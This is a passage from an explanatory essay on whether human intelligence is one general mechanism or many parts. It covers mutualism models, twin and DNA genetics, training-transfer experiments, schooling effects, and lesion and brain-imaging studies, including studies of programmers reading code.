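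Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*

Each ability's final level is its own limit plus a fraction of every other ability's final level. Suppose a person has only two abilities, vocabulary with a limit of 10 and reasoning with a limit of 6, and each adds a fifth of its level to the other. Vocabulary ends at 11.67 (10 + 0.2 × 8.33) and reasoning at 8.33 (6 + 0.2 × 11.67). Across many people whose two limits are equally variable but uncorrelated, the abilities would correlate at 0.38.

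With more abilities, much weaker help between them is enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on the abilities were unrelated, but each ability added 5 per cent of its level to every other. The correlations came out close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Solving the model's equations gives each ability a final level of (*Kᵢ* + 0.2*S*)/1.05, where *Kᵢ* is that ability's own limit and *S* is the sum of the person's 16 limits. Because *S* is the same for all of a person's abilities, they all correlate, at 0.51. But *S* is a total, so one person might have a high *S* because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language. If *g* were a single cause, both would have more of the same thing.

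The model can also reproduce Carroll's hierarchy. When the simulated abilities helped others in the same group more (8 per cent) than those in different groups (2 per cent), the results contained four group factors with a general factor above them. The model allows some abilities to hinder one another, as long as most of the effects are helpful. For example, a child who spends every evening on chess has no time for reading.

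If abilities start out unrelated and become connected as they grow, as the mutualism model proposes, infants' test scores should correlate only weakly with their later scores. In 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18. Very young children are difficult to test, however, so low correlations in infancy might reflect poor measurement. The model also implies that *g* should strengthen with age, but the psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued that it is about as strong at age three as it is later. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his reasoning.

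### Following children over time

A general cause and mutual help between abilities can produce identical correlations at a single age, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by testing the same people more than once. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested the vocabulary and pattern reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They compared three explanations. In the first, growth in *g* raises both scores. In the second, the psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning helps vocabulary but vocabulary doesn't help reasoning. In the third, mutualism, each helps the other.

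The mutualism model fitted best by a wide margin, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. Among people who started with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning. Likewise, among people who started with the same vocabulary score, those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. The standardised effects were 0.20 standard deviations from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.16 from reasoning to vocabulary.

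Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis with 227 children tested at ages six, seven and eight. The 2017 paper had predicted larger effects in younger children because they develop faster. The effects were larger, at 0.33 and 0.45 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.22 and 0.28 from reasoning to vocabulary. To check that the method wasn't biased towards mutualism, Kievit and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of data in which *g* drove all the growth. The method correctly identified *g* in 999 of them.

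*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) argues that the effect may be an illusion. Suppose two people both score 29 on a reasoning test, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because the two abilities usually go together, she is probably the better reasoner and was unlucky on the day, so her score is likely to rise next time even if neither person's ability has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any analysis that compares people with equal starting scores.

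When Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data without equalising the starting scores, the effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning fell from 0.20 to −0.02. They also ran the analysis backwards in time, which should have reversed the sign of a real effect. The estimates remained slightly positive but were too small to distinguish from zero.

However, their preferred analysis could hide a real effect. The average score on the reasoning test was 29 and the highest was 35, so many good reasoners had little room to improve. People with large vocabularies tended to be among them. The simulation of 1,000 data sets tested whether the method could detect a growing *g*, not two stable abilities obscured by chance, so it does not settle the question.

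More recent studies have made the case for mutualism look weaker. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, followed German pupils through four years of primary school. Cognitive ability scores predicted later achievement in mathematics, but the effects of mathematics achievement on later cognitive ability were all below 0.20, the smallest size the researchers considered important in practice. The study began with 1,726 children, but only 366 had complete results. And it tested whether a school subject improves general ability, rather than whether two basic abilities help each other.

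In 2026 Ren and colleagues reported that associative learning and fluid reasoning strengthened each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) could not obtain the original data, so for their August reply, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, they simulated data with the same correlations and analysed them in five ways. Only the original type of analysis suggested that either ability promoted growth in the other, and in that analysis the effect of reasoning on learning was not statistically significant.

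Mutualism can produce a positive manifold in a model, but researchers have not established how much of the one in real test scores it explains. An experiment would provide stronger evidence than more observation. In the version of the model with 16 abilities, permanently raising one ability by six points would eventually raise each of the others by one point.

### Genes that affect many abilities

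Twin studies can show whether the same genetic differences affect different abilities. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers can correlate one twin's vocabulary score with the other twin's reasoning score. Suppose this correlation is 0.40 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Sharing the other half of these genes raises the correlation by 0.15, so sharing all of them contributes about 0.30. If genes also account for half of the variance in each test, the genetic correlation between vocabulary and reasoning is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. This assumes that identical twins' upbringings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect their scores.

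Genetic correlations in real studies are often at least this high. In a 2005 review, Robert Plomin and Yulia Kovas put the average genetic correlation between school abilities such as reading and mathematics at about 0.7. They proposed that most of the relevant genes are "generalist genes", which affect many abilities.

Researchers can now look for the same pattern in DNA. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed common genetic variants in people who had taken up to seven cognitive tests, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people for each test. Common variants explain only part of the differences in people's scores. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of that part, with a range of 9 to 95 per cent across the tests.

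The genetic evidence makes it unlikely that the positive manifold is entirely due to some children having better schools or richer parents. But it does not show that different abilities use the same mechanism. A kettle, a radio and a fridge all work badly if the power supply is poor, but they are still separate machines. Similarly, a gene that affects how well neurons grow or how efficiently they use energy could influence many specialised parts of the brain. Critics of the research on mice made a similar point about harmful mutations.

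Mutualism can also create genetic correlations. Suppose that each gene directly influences the limit of only one of the 16 abilities. A gene that improves memory would still indirectly improve everything that memory helps a child to learn. Under the same equations as before, the genetic parts of any two abilities would correlate at 0.51.

People's choice of partners can also make abilities correlate. If people with large vocabularies tend to have children with people who reason well, many of those children will inherit genetic variants for both. Richard Border and colleagues showed in 2022 that this kind of pairing can make two traits look genetically related even when they have no genes in common.

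### What the scores can say about the four answers

The positive manifold counts against the view that each domain has its own module only if the modules are completely isolated. Separate modules could still produce it if the same genes affected them all, or if the modules helped one another develop, as in mutualism.

*g* is also weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it may seem, because Thomson's hundred elements would produce it too. It reflects only differences among people, not what they all have in common.

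Researchers call the difference between a person's scores in two areas, such as mathematics and verbal skills, an ability tilt. Large tilts are common even when scores correlate strongly. If two tests each have a standard deviation of 100 points and correlate at 0.7, the difference between a person's scores has a standard deviation of 77 points. If the average scores are equal and the differences follow a bell curve, about one person in five will score at least 100 points higher on one test than on the other.

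In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 people who had taken the SAT, a US college admission test, by age 13 and scored in roughly the top 1 per cent for their age. Over the next 25 years, those with higher total scores tended to achieve more. Those with a tilt towards mathematics were more likely to get patents or academic posts in science, and those with a verbal tilt were more likely to publish novels or get posts in the humanities. Thomas Coyle and colleagues found in 2014 that tilts also predicted which subjects US students chose at college.

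If people differed only in a single mechanism, they would not have stable tilts. But a defender of the single-mechanism answer could argue that children who enjoy mathematics practise it more, and that this had already affected their scores by age 13. The toolbox and shared-faculties answers can explain tilts more directly, as differences in the tools or faculties. None of these explanations requires a separate module for novels or patents, because the tilts are between broad areas.

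Thomson's model suggests a way to estimate how many parts the mind has. If there were 10 elements and each test used a random 5, most correlations would be 0.4 or 0.6, but about a fifth would be 0.2 or 0.8. With 1,000 elements and a random 500 per test, nearly all the correlations would be within 0.05 of 0.5. Real correlations vary widely and form clusters, as we would expect from a small number of faculties. But real tests don't use random sets of elements. Two tests about words might share many narrow tools, which would form a cluster that looked like a single verbal faculty.

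Studies of how people learn a single modern skill can reveal more than general test scores. In 2020 Chantel Prat and colleagues taught Python programming to 36 adults in ten 45-minute sessions. Fluid reasoning and working memory accounted for 34 per cent of the variance in how well people learned. Aptitude for foreign languages accounted for another 17 per cent, and skill with numbers for only 2 per cent. The sample was small and the lessons covered only the basics, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. But the results suggest that beginners rely partly on general abilities and partly on a more specialised one that people also use to learn foreign languages.

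## Training experiments in people

The Python study identified some of the abilities that help people learn to program. Training experiments test the reverse, whether learning one thing makes people better at something else. Researchers test everyone on two tasks, train only some of them on the first, and then test everyone again. If both tasks depend on the same machinery, and practice improves it, the trained group should improve more on the second task than the control group.

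If practicing one task improves people's performance on another, that shows the tasks have something in common, though it may be as narrow as a way of moving the eyes across a page. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the tasks may share a faculty that practice did not change. Practice may only add knowledge that suits the first task. A year of chess, for example, might teach a player only to remember particular positions.

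In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student had practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours, and the longest string he could manage grew from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many of the digits in groups, as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six. He had learned a method for remembering digits, but his working memory apparently had not grown.

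### Identical elements

Around 1900 many teachers believed that subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthened the mind in general. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) described experiments that cast doubt on this. One subject, W, practised marking the verbs in English texts for about 250 minutes, and then needed 30 per cent less time and made half as many errors. But W's time for marking other parts of speech fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

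Five people practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy on other pairs of letters improved most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, and only on pages that looked like the practice pages. Thorndike and Woodworth argued that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two share "identical elements", such as looking for an *s* or reading columns of the same width. They regarded attention itself as a collection of such specific habits.

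This is close to the toolbox answer, but the evidence was weak. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough, and the participants labelled T and W were probably the two of them. Adults have paid attention to things all their lives, so four hours of marking verbs is unlikely to make them more attentive. The theory also predicts little until someone specifies what counts as an element. If comparing relations counts, identical elements could produce transfer between almost any two subjects, as the shared-faculties answer would predict.

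### Brain training, chess and music

Working memory is an obvious faculty to train, because people with more of it tend to reason better. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had volunteers watch squares appear on a screen while a voice read out letters. They had to notice whenever a square or letter matched the one a few steps earlier. After up to 19 days of practice, the volunteers had improved more at pattern reasoning than people who had not trained.

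People who do nothing are a poor control group, because they have no reason to expect an improvement. In 2016 Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited 50 students with two flyers, one promising mental benefits and one neutral. After an hour of training, students who had answered the first flyer gained 5 to 10 IQ points, while the others gained nothing. An hour's practice can't have made that difference, so it must have come from what the students expected or from the kind of student each flyer attracted. Researchers can reduce this problem with an active control group, which spends the same time on something that seems equally worthwhile. In a 2013 study by Thomas Redick and colleagues, the control group practised searching for shapes on a screen. After 20 sessions, the group that trained memory was no better at reasoning than the control group.

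Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually give effects in standard deviations. On an IQ test, 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 points. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training reliably improved scores on other tests of working memory immediately afterwards, but it produced no convincing gains in reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic compared with active control groups. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not find larger gains in these abilities.

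In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet estimated the average effects of working memory training in children at 0.46 for near transfer, to other memory tests, and 0.12 for far transfer. *Working memory training in typically developing children* later analysed results from 2,375 children and found larger near effects on tests that more closely resembled the training, and far effects close to zero. We would expect this if children were learning skills that suited one kind of task. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* found the same lack of far transfer in 50 studies of a commercial training programme. Older adults keep some of their gains in working memory, according to *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults*, but the effect on their reasoning is very small and may be due to chance.

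John Jerrim and colleagues reported a trial in 100 English primary schools in 2016, in which a year of chess lessons made no difference to mathematics scores a year after the lessons ended. Sala and Gobet's meta-analysis from the same year found that chess lessons had an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations for school subjects and mental abilities, but few of the studies had active control groups.

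In 2020, Sala and Gobet found a similar pattern for music lessons. The lessons seemed to have an effect of about 0.2 in studies that neither assigned children at random nor used active controls, and almost none in better studies. However, *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of the same data, argues that Sala and Gobet excluded near-transfer results unevenly, and it finds a significant benefit from music.

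In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined meta-analyses of memory training, video games, chess and music. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero. An average may hide programmes that work, though *Cognitive Training*, a critical review, points out that some programmes will look better than others by chance alone.

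These results are strong evidence that a few weeks of exercises do not enlarge a general capacity. They don't show that people lack one, since the trainees may have been in the same position as the student who learned to recall 79 digits. They also barely test mutualism, the idea that abilities help one another grow. In the model with 16 abilities, a lasting gain of 0.46 in memory would raise each of the other abilities by less than 0.08, and a simple trial would need more than 2,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase that small.

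### Learning to program

*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) pooled 539 effects from 105 studies and found a very different result, with an average benefit of 0.49. The benefit was 0.75 for near transfer, with a wide margin of error (0.39 to 1.11), and 0.47 for far transfer. The largest far-transfer benefits were in creative thinking (0.73) and mathematics (0.57). The benefit for reasoning was 0.37, and the smallest were for literacy and school achievement. *The transfer effects of computational thinking*, a later meta-analysis of teaching pupils to approach problems as a programmer would, also reports a significant benefit in other subjects.

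If programming really raised reasoning by 0.37, it would do far more than exercises designed to improve reasoning. Some of the benefit is probably not real, because Scherer and colleagues found significantly larger effects in studies without active controls, and larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Some of the rest may be nearer transfer than the label suggests. In Logo, a programming language for children, pupils draw shapes by telling a "turtle" how far to move and how many degrees to turn. Pupils who do this for a term are studying angles, so they should do better on a geometry test even if their general reasoning hasn't improved.

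Two older studies of Logo suggest that training can carry over when it teaches a skill that other tasks also need. In 1984 Roy Pea and Midian Kurland found that children who had spent a year programming were no better than their classmates at planning an efficient way to do classroom chores. In 1988 David Klahr and Sharon Carver taught children an explicit routine for finding the mistake in a program: compare the result with the plan, work out what kind of error would explain the difference, and look in the part of the program where that error is likely to be. The children then became better at finding mistakes in written directions unrelated to computers. This is how a toolbox would behave, because debugging is a subtask in many domains and the children could use their new tool wherever it occurred.

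### The general and the doctor

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied transfer in students who had read a single story. They asked the students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so their effects add up only where they meet.

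Before trying the problem, some students read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Many roads led to it, but the dictator inside had laid mines on them that would explode under a large force. The general split his army into small groups and sent each down a different road so that they all arrived together. The table shows the results of four experiments, with about 12 to 50 students in each row.

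| What students did before the medical problem | Hint that it might help? | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 8% |
| Read the story of the fortress | Yes | 76% |
| Read a story in which the general split his army for a parade | Yes | 49% |
| Thought of splitting the army themselves | Yes | 41% |
| Memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones | Yes | 92% |
| Memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones | No | 20% |
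| Memorised only the fortress story | No | 41% |

The students who memorised three stories remembered the fortress story equally well with or without the hint, so forgetting can't explain the gap between 92 and 20 per cent. The hint was only that one of the stories might help, so students still had to work out which one and how. In another version, students spent ten minutes on the medical problem, memorised the story and went back to the problem. Only 35 per cent then solved it without a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint made a significant difference.

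Nearly everyone could therefore match an army with rays and a fortress with a tumour once they thought to try. This is difficult to explain if people have separate mechanisms for reasoning about war and about medicine. The result is weaker evidence that analogy works equally well on every subject, because both problems are about routes to a central point. Many students mentioned the story's remark that the roads ran outwards "like spokes on a wheel", so they may have relied on an ability to picture space. Gick and Holyoak also discuss an earlier study by Stephen Reed and colleagues, in which people solved two river-crossing puzzles with similar structures. Solving one helped with the other only when the researchers explained which parts corresponded. This may be because puzzles with many moves overload working memory.

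Most students had more trouble noticing the analogy than using it. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak report that summarising one story, or reading a statement of its principle, did little to help. Describing what two such stories had in common helped much more, especially when students put the shared principle into words. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next, but that people seldom use an example that comes from a different field and looks unlike the problem. Pupils who have learned chess may likewise fail to think of it during a mathematics test.

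### What schooling changes

Most brain-training programmes last no more than a few dozen hours, while a school year lasts roughly a thousand. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 effects from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. An extra year of education raised IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points, and the benefit lasted into old age.

Children who do well on tests also tend to stay at school longer, so the studies had to separate cause from effect. Some compared people who had the same scores before their education diverged, and found a gain of about 1 point per extra year of schooling. Others used changes in the law, and found about 2. For example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway estimated in 2012 that each extra year of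 schooling caused by this change raised young men's scores at about age 19 by 3.7 points. The largest estimates, about 5 points, came from comparing children born just before the cut-off date for starting school with those born just after it, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in every broad kind of ability the studies measured. Schooling might have raised *g*, or it might have improved many of the particular skills that schools teach. The pattern of gains can help distinguish these two explanations. If schooling raised *g* by 0.2 standard deviations and changed nothing else, each test's gain would be 0.2 times its loading. The four made-up tests from the last section, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, would gain 0.16 for reasoning, 0.14 for vocabulary, 0.12 for arithmetic and 0.10 for memory. Larger gains in vocabulary and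 arithmetic than in reasoning would suggest that schooling improved particular skills.

In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary compared these explanations using data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at about 70. Among people with the same score at 11, those with more education did better at 70. The best-fitting model linked education directly to scores on some of the tests, with no effect on *g*.

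Swedish conscription allowed a cleaner comparison because 18-year-old men took the army's tests on nearly random dates, so some had had more days of school than others of the same age. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues found in 2015 that ten extra school days raised scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, which would be nearly 3 IQ points over a school year of 180 days. Scores on logic and spatial tests did not rise. But these men had already spent a decade or more in school, and the first years might affect reasoning even if the last ones do not.

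## Brain injury and brain imaging

A stroke or a tumour can destroy one region of the brain and leave the rest working. Studying such damage is a more direct way to find out whether two abilities share mechanisms than studying the effects of school lessons, which change abilities slowly and often several at once. If both abilities depend on the same region, damage to it should harm both.

The other main method is functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity while people do tasks. A scan can show that a region is active during a task but, unlike an injury, it can't show that the task depends on that region. For example, scans often show activity on both sides of the brain when people use language, yet most language disorders follow damage to the left side.

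Even if two tasks activate the same region, they may use it differently. The smallest unit in a typical scan is a cube about 3 millimetres across, which holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. The tasks might use different neurons within the cube, or the same neurons for different calculations.

Injuries are also difficult to interpret. One artery often supplies several regions, so a stroke can destroy adjacent regions with unrelated functions. Damage can also cut nerve fibres that pass through the injured area, which disables a distant region that looks healthy. Few patients had their abilities tested before they became ill, so researchers usually estimate earlier ability from how well patients read aloud words with irregular spellings, a skill that tends to survive brain damage.

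### Losing one ability and keeping another

A patient who can multiply but not subtract may have lost something that only subtraction needs, or may find subtraction harder. To rule out the second explanation, researchers look for another patient who can subtract but not multiply. They call such a pair a double dissociation.

Arithmetic is a clear example. One patient with damage to the left parietal lobe, in the upper back part of the brain, was worse at subtraction than at multiplication, very slow at estimating, and poor at comparing quantities, whether shown as digits or dots. Another patient had semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of what words mean, mainly affecting the left temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. This patient was worse at multiplication than at subtraction, but could still estimate and deal with groups of dots.

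The likely explanation is that people remember multiplication tables as phrases but work out subtractions with a sense of quantity. Arithmetic therefore depends on at least two parts of the mind, each with other uses, as the toolbox answer predicts. But a double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks have nothing in common. Multiplication and subtraction might both need working memory, which both patients may still have had.

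Researchers have used aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, to test whether calculation depends on grammar. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men in their fifties with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. When the men heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", they did no better than chance at choosing between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed. Yet they could solve both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, where order also matters, and expressions with brackets inside brackets. They did the sums in digits because some of them had great difficulty with number words.

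In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man with a similarly severe loss of grammar could still reason about causes and what other people believed. These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that adults need sentences for all complex thought. They are less of a problem for Carruthers's proposal that language combines the results of different modules, because doing a sum may not require combining any.

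The three men had learned arithmetic long before they lost their language, and one was a professor with advanced mathematical training. As The Psychologist pointed out, people might still need language to learn mathematics. Number problems and aphasia often occur together. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, roughly 30 per cent of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, and the worst cases tend to be people who have lost nearly all language. But strokes often damage neighbouring regions together, so this overlap doesn't show that the two abilities depend on the same brain mechanisms. A few clear exceptions, like these three men, are enough to show that calculation can survive without grammar.

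### The multiple-demand network

Some brain regions, mainly in the parietal lobes and in the frontal lobes behind the forehead, become more active during many kinds of difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan named them the multiple-demand network. Researchers can find the network by comparing brain activity during hard and easy versions of a task, such as remembering eight positions in a grid instead of four. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists many things that activate it, including working memory, holding back a response and switching attention.

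Duncan and his colleagues think the network selects and assembles the parts of a task that matter at each step. This could explain why people with lower fluid intelligence make more mistakes as the number of rules increases, even when they know that some of the rules don't currently apply. Such a network would be useful in almost any domain.

In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients, each with damage to one part of the brain, to find out whether fluid intelligence needs the multiple-demand network. They mapped the network in 63 healthy people and the language regions in 220 others, then estimated how much of each the patients had lost. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30, compared with 0.04 for the language regions.

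The pattern was different when patients named as many words as they could that began with a particular letter. After Woolgar and colleagues allowed for fluid intelligence, damage to the language regions predicted lower scores (−0.28), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not. This is a double dissociation between two networks that lie side by side in the frontal lobes. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in how much people lost, and the study excluded anyone with obvious aphasia.

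A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), reached a different conclusion. It tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on 12 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence in which each puzzle is a pattern of shapes with a piece missing.

| Where the damage was | People | Average score out of 12 |
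|---|---|---|
| No damage | 165 | 8.7 |
| Left frontal lobe | 69 | 7.7 |
| Right frontal lobe | 77 | 6.5 |
| Elsewhere on the left | 39 | 8.0 |
| Elsewhere on the right | 42 | 8.1 |

Only the patients with frontal damage scored reliably below the healthy group, by about 0.9 standard deviations when the damage was on the right side and 0.4 when it was on the left. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted the scores. Cipolotti and colleagues suggest that parietal regions may be active in scans only because people have to look at the puzzles.

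Their comparison was not a strong test of the whole network. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, only 23 had no damage to it. The researchers measured damage as the share of each injury that fell inside the network. By that measure, a tiny injury entirely within the network scores 100 per cent, while a stroke that destroys ten times as much of the network and an equal amount of tissue outside it scores 50 per cent. Woolgar and colleagues used the amount of tissue lost, which is a better guide to how much of the network still works.

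The two teams disagree most about the parietal lobes. Woolgar's team had found a correlation of −0.65 between network damage and fluid intelligence in only nine patients with parietal injuries, while Cipolotti's team found −0.06 in about 20. With so few patients, a true correlation of around −0.3 would be compatible with both results. The teams agree more about the frontal lobes, because some of the right frontal areas that Cipolotti's team identified belong to the multiple-demand network.

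Fluid intelligence may itself have separable parts. An earlier, smaller study by Cipolotti's team found that only right frontal damage impaired performance on Raven's puzzles, and only left frontal damage impaired performance on a verbal reasoning test. If larger studies confirm this, it will be hard to argue that the frontal lobes carry out one general procedure that works the same way on every kind of material.

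### Mapping *g* in injured brains

Raven's puzzles are only one test, so other researchers have looked for the regions that affect *g*. Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, derived *g* from several tests of 241 patients. Lower *g* was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and to the fibres connecting them. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, told Caltech that *g* might have depended on how the whole brain works, with no special role for particular areas, but that they had not found this.

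*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, August 2026) produced a wider map of *g* from 23 tests in 473 patients. It linked *g* to the area where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and to broken connections across much of the left hemisphere and between the two hemispheres. Both studies used patients from a registry in Iowa, so they aren't fully independent.

The choice of tests may explain part of the conflict with Cipolotti's right frontal result. Sozer's battery included many verbal tests, and damage to the left temporal lobe often harms language. Cipolotti used visual puzzles and excluded patients with marked language problems. Sozer and colleagues note that they used roughly equal numbers of verbal and visual tests, and that the map for language was partly separate from the map for *g*. But they did not design the study to explain why *g* appeared on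 the left.

Using *g* is also problematic in people who have had strokes. Suppose language and spatial reasoning depended on entirely separate regions supplied by the same artery. Strokes would often damage both, so patients' scores would correlate even if the regions never worked together. Sozer and colleagues adjusted for the size of each injury, but that doesn't remove the effect of where injuries tend to occur.

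Still, separating *g* from narrower abilities can help explain a patient's difficulties. Sozer and colleagues describe two patients with low scores for visual and spatial ability. One had damage on the right side and average *g*. The other had damage on the left, low *g*, and normal spatial ability once the researchers accounted for *g*. Accounting for *g* also made the maps for language, memory, spatial ability and speed more distinct across the whole sample. These results fit process overlap theory, which proposes that each test relies on both shared and specialised parts. In an earlier analysis of 402 patients from the registry, *g* was statistically indistinguishable from working memory, a plausible shared faculty.

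Studies of healthy people also suggest that connections matter. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* compared brain scans of nearly 39,000 people and found that those with higher *g* tended to have more fibres between many pairs of regions. The strongest effects were close to 0.3, about as large as the effect of brain size. In *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing*, people who did better on the test had two frontal and two parietal regions with more varied links to other brain systems, but their brain regions were not more connected overall. These findings are compatible with some regions being especially important, because a region can be essential and still depend on its connections to do its job.

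### Programmers in the scanner

The simplest way to test whether the brain has separate machinery for programming is to see which regions people use to read code. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) compared code with the same problems written in ordinary sentences. The code was in Python or in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. The multiple-demand network responded strongly to both kinds of code. The language regions responded strongly to the sentences but weakly or not at all to code.

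Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 programmers with at least five years' experience. Reading code activated frontal and parietal regions that also responded to formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics. The pattern of activity differed between "for" loops, which repeat an instruction, and "if" statements, which run one only if a condition is met. This suggests that the regions were processing the program's logic, not just responding to the task's difficulty.

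These results are compatible with the study by Prat and colleagues, in which aptitude for foreign languages predicted how well beginners learned Python. A talent for learning languages could help beginners learn the words and rules of an unfamiliar system, even if the brain's language regions contribute little to the different task of working out what a finished program does.

Scans of expert programmers also can't show whether training created the regions' response to code. Yun-Fei Liu, Colin Wilson and Marina Bedny (2025) scanned 22 students before and after a first course in Python. Before the course, when the students read descriptions of programs in plain English, frontal and parietal regions were already active, and their activity patterns differed between loops and conditions. After a term of lessons, reading Python activated the same network, with similar patterns. The students had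 apparently learned to use an existing ability with a new notation.

They might have learned to follow such instructions at school or from recipes, so the study doesn't show that the ability is innate. But it is evidence against the idea that programmers need to develop an entirely new mechanism.

Practice also seems to add more specialised skills. *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* reports that researchers could tell from brain activity what type of program someone was looking at, more accurately for better programmers. The relevant areas were spread across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. Writing code may use a different set of areas. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use* discusses a 2020 study by Ryan Krueger and colleagues in which writing code involved areas on the right side of the brain associated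 with planning and spatial ability, and brain activity was quite different from that during prose writing.

### Mathematics and physics

In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene asked 15 mathematicians and 15 other academics to judge whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. The mathematicians used much the same frontal, parietal and lower temporal areas for algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. Statements about other subjects activated areas involved in the meaning of words. The mathematical areas also responded to digits and simple sums in both groups, so advanced mathematics seems to build on parts of the brain that people already use for numbers.

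Some of those areas overlap with the multiple-demand network, so part of the activity could reflect general problem-solving. *Math on cortex* argues that short, simple number tasks may hide the frontal lobes' contribution, and that longer and more advanced mathematics may use the multiple-demand network together with more specialised brain areas.

Robert Mason and Marcel Just's 2016 study of physics concepts found more variety. They scanned nine physics and engineering students as they thought about 30 concepts, such as momentum and gravity. A computer program ranked the concepts by how well they matched the brain activity. On average, it ranked the concept the student was thinking about above about three-quarters of the others, compared with half for guessing. It did nearly as well on a student whose scans it had not been trained on.

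Four themes explained much of the activity: picturing motion, regular repetition, equations and the flow of energy. Mason and Just suggest that physics students use brain systems that people already have for other purposes. For example, understanding waves might draw on systems for following rhythms. This is close to Pinker's account of how people extend intuitive ideas about the world, and it fits the view of intelligence as a toolbox better than the view of it as a single procedure. The study included only nine students, so the themes need checking in larger samples.

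People who learn the same material also come to represent it in similar ways. *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students* describes scans of undergraduates watching lectures during a 13-week computer science course. Students whose brain responses were more like their classmates' did better in the final exam. In both this study and the physics study, the students were learning ideas that other people had already worked out, not inventing a theory.

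### Analogy and building design

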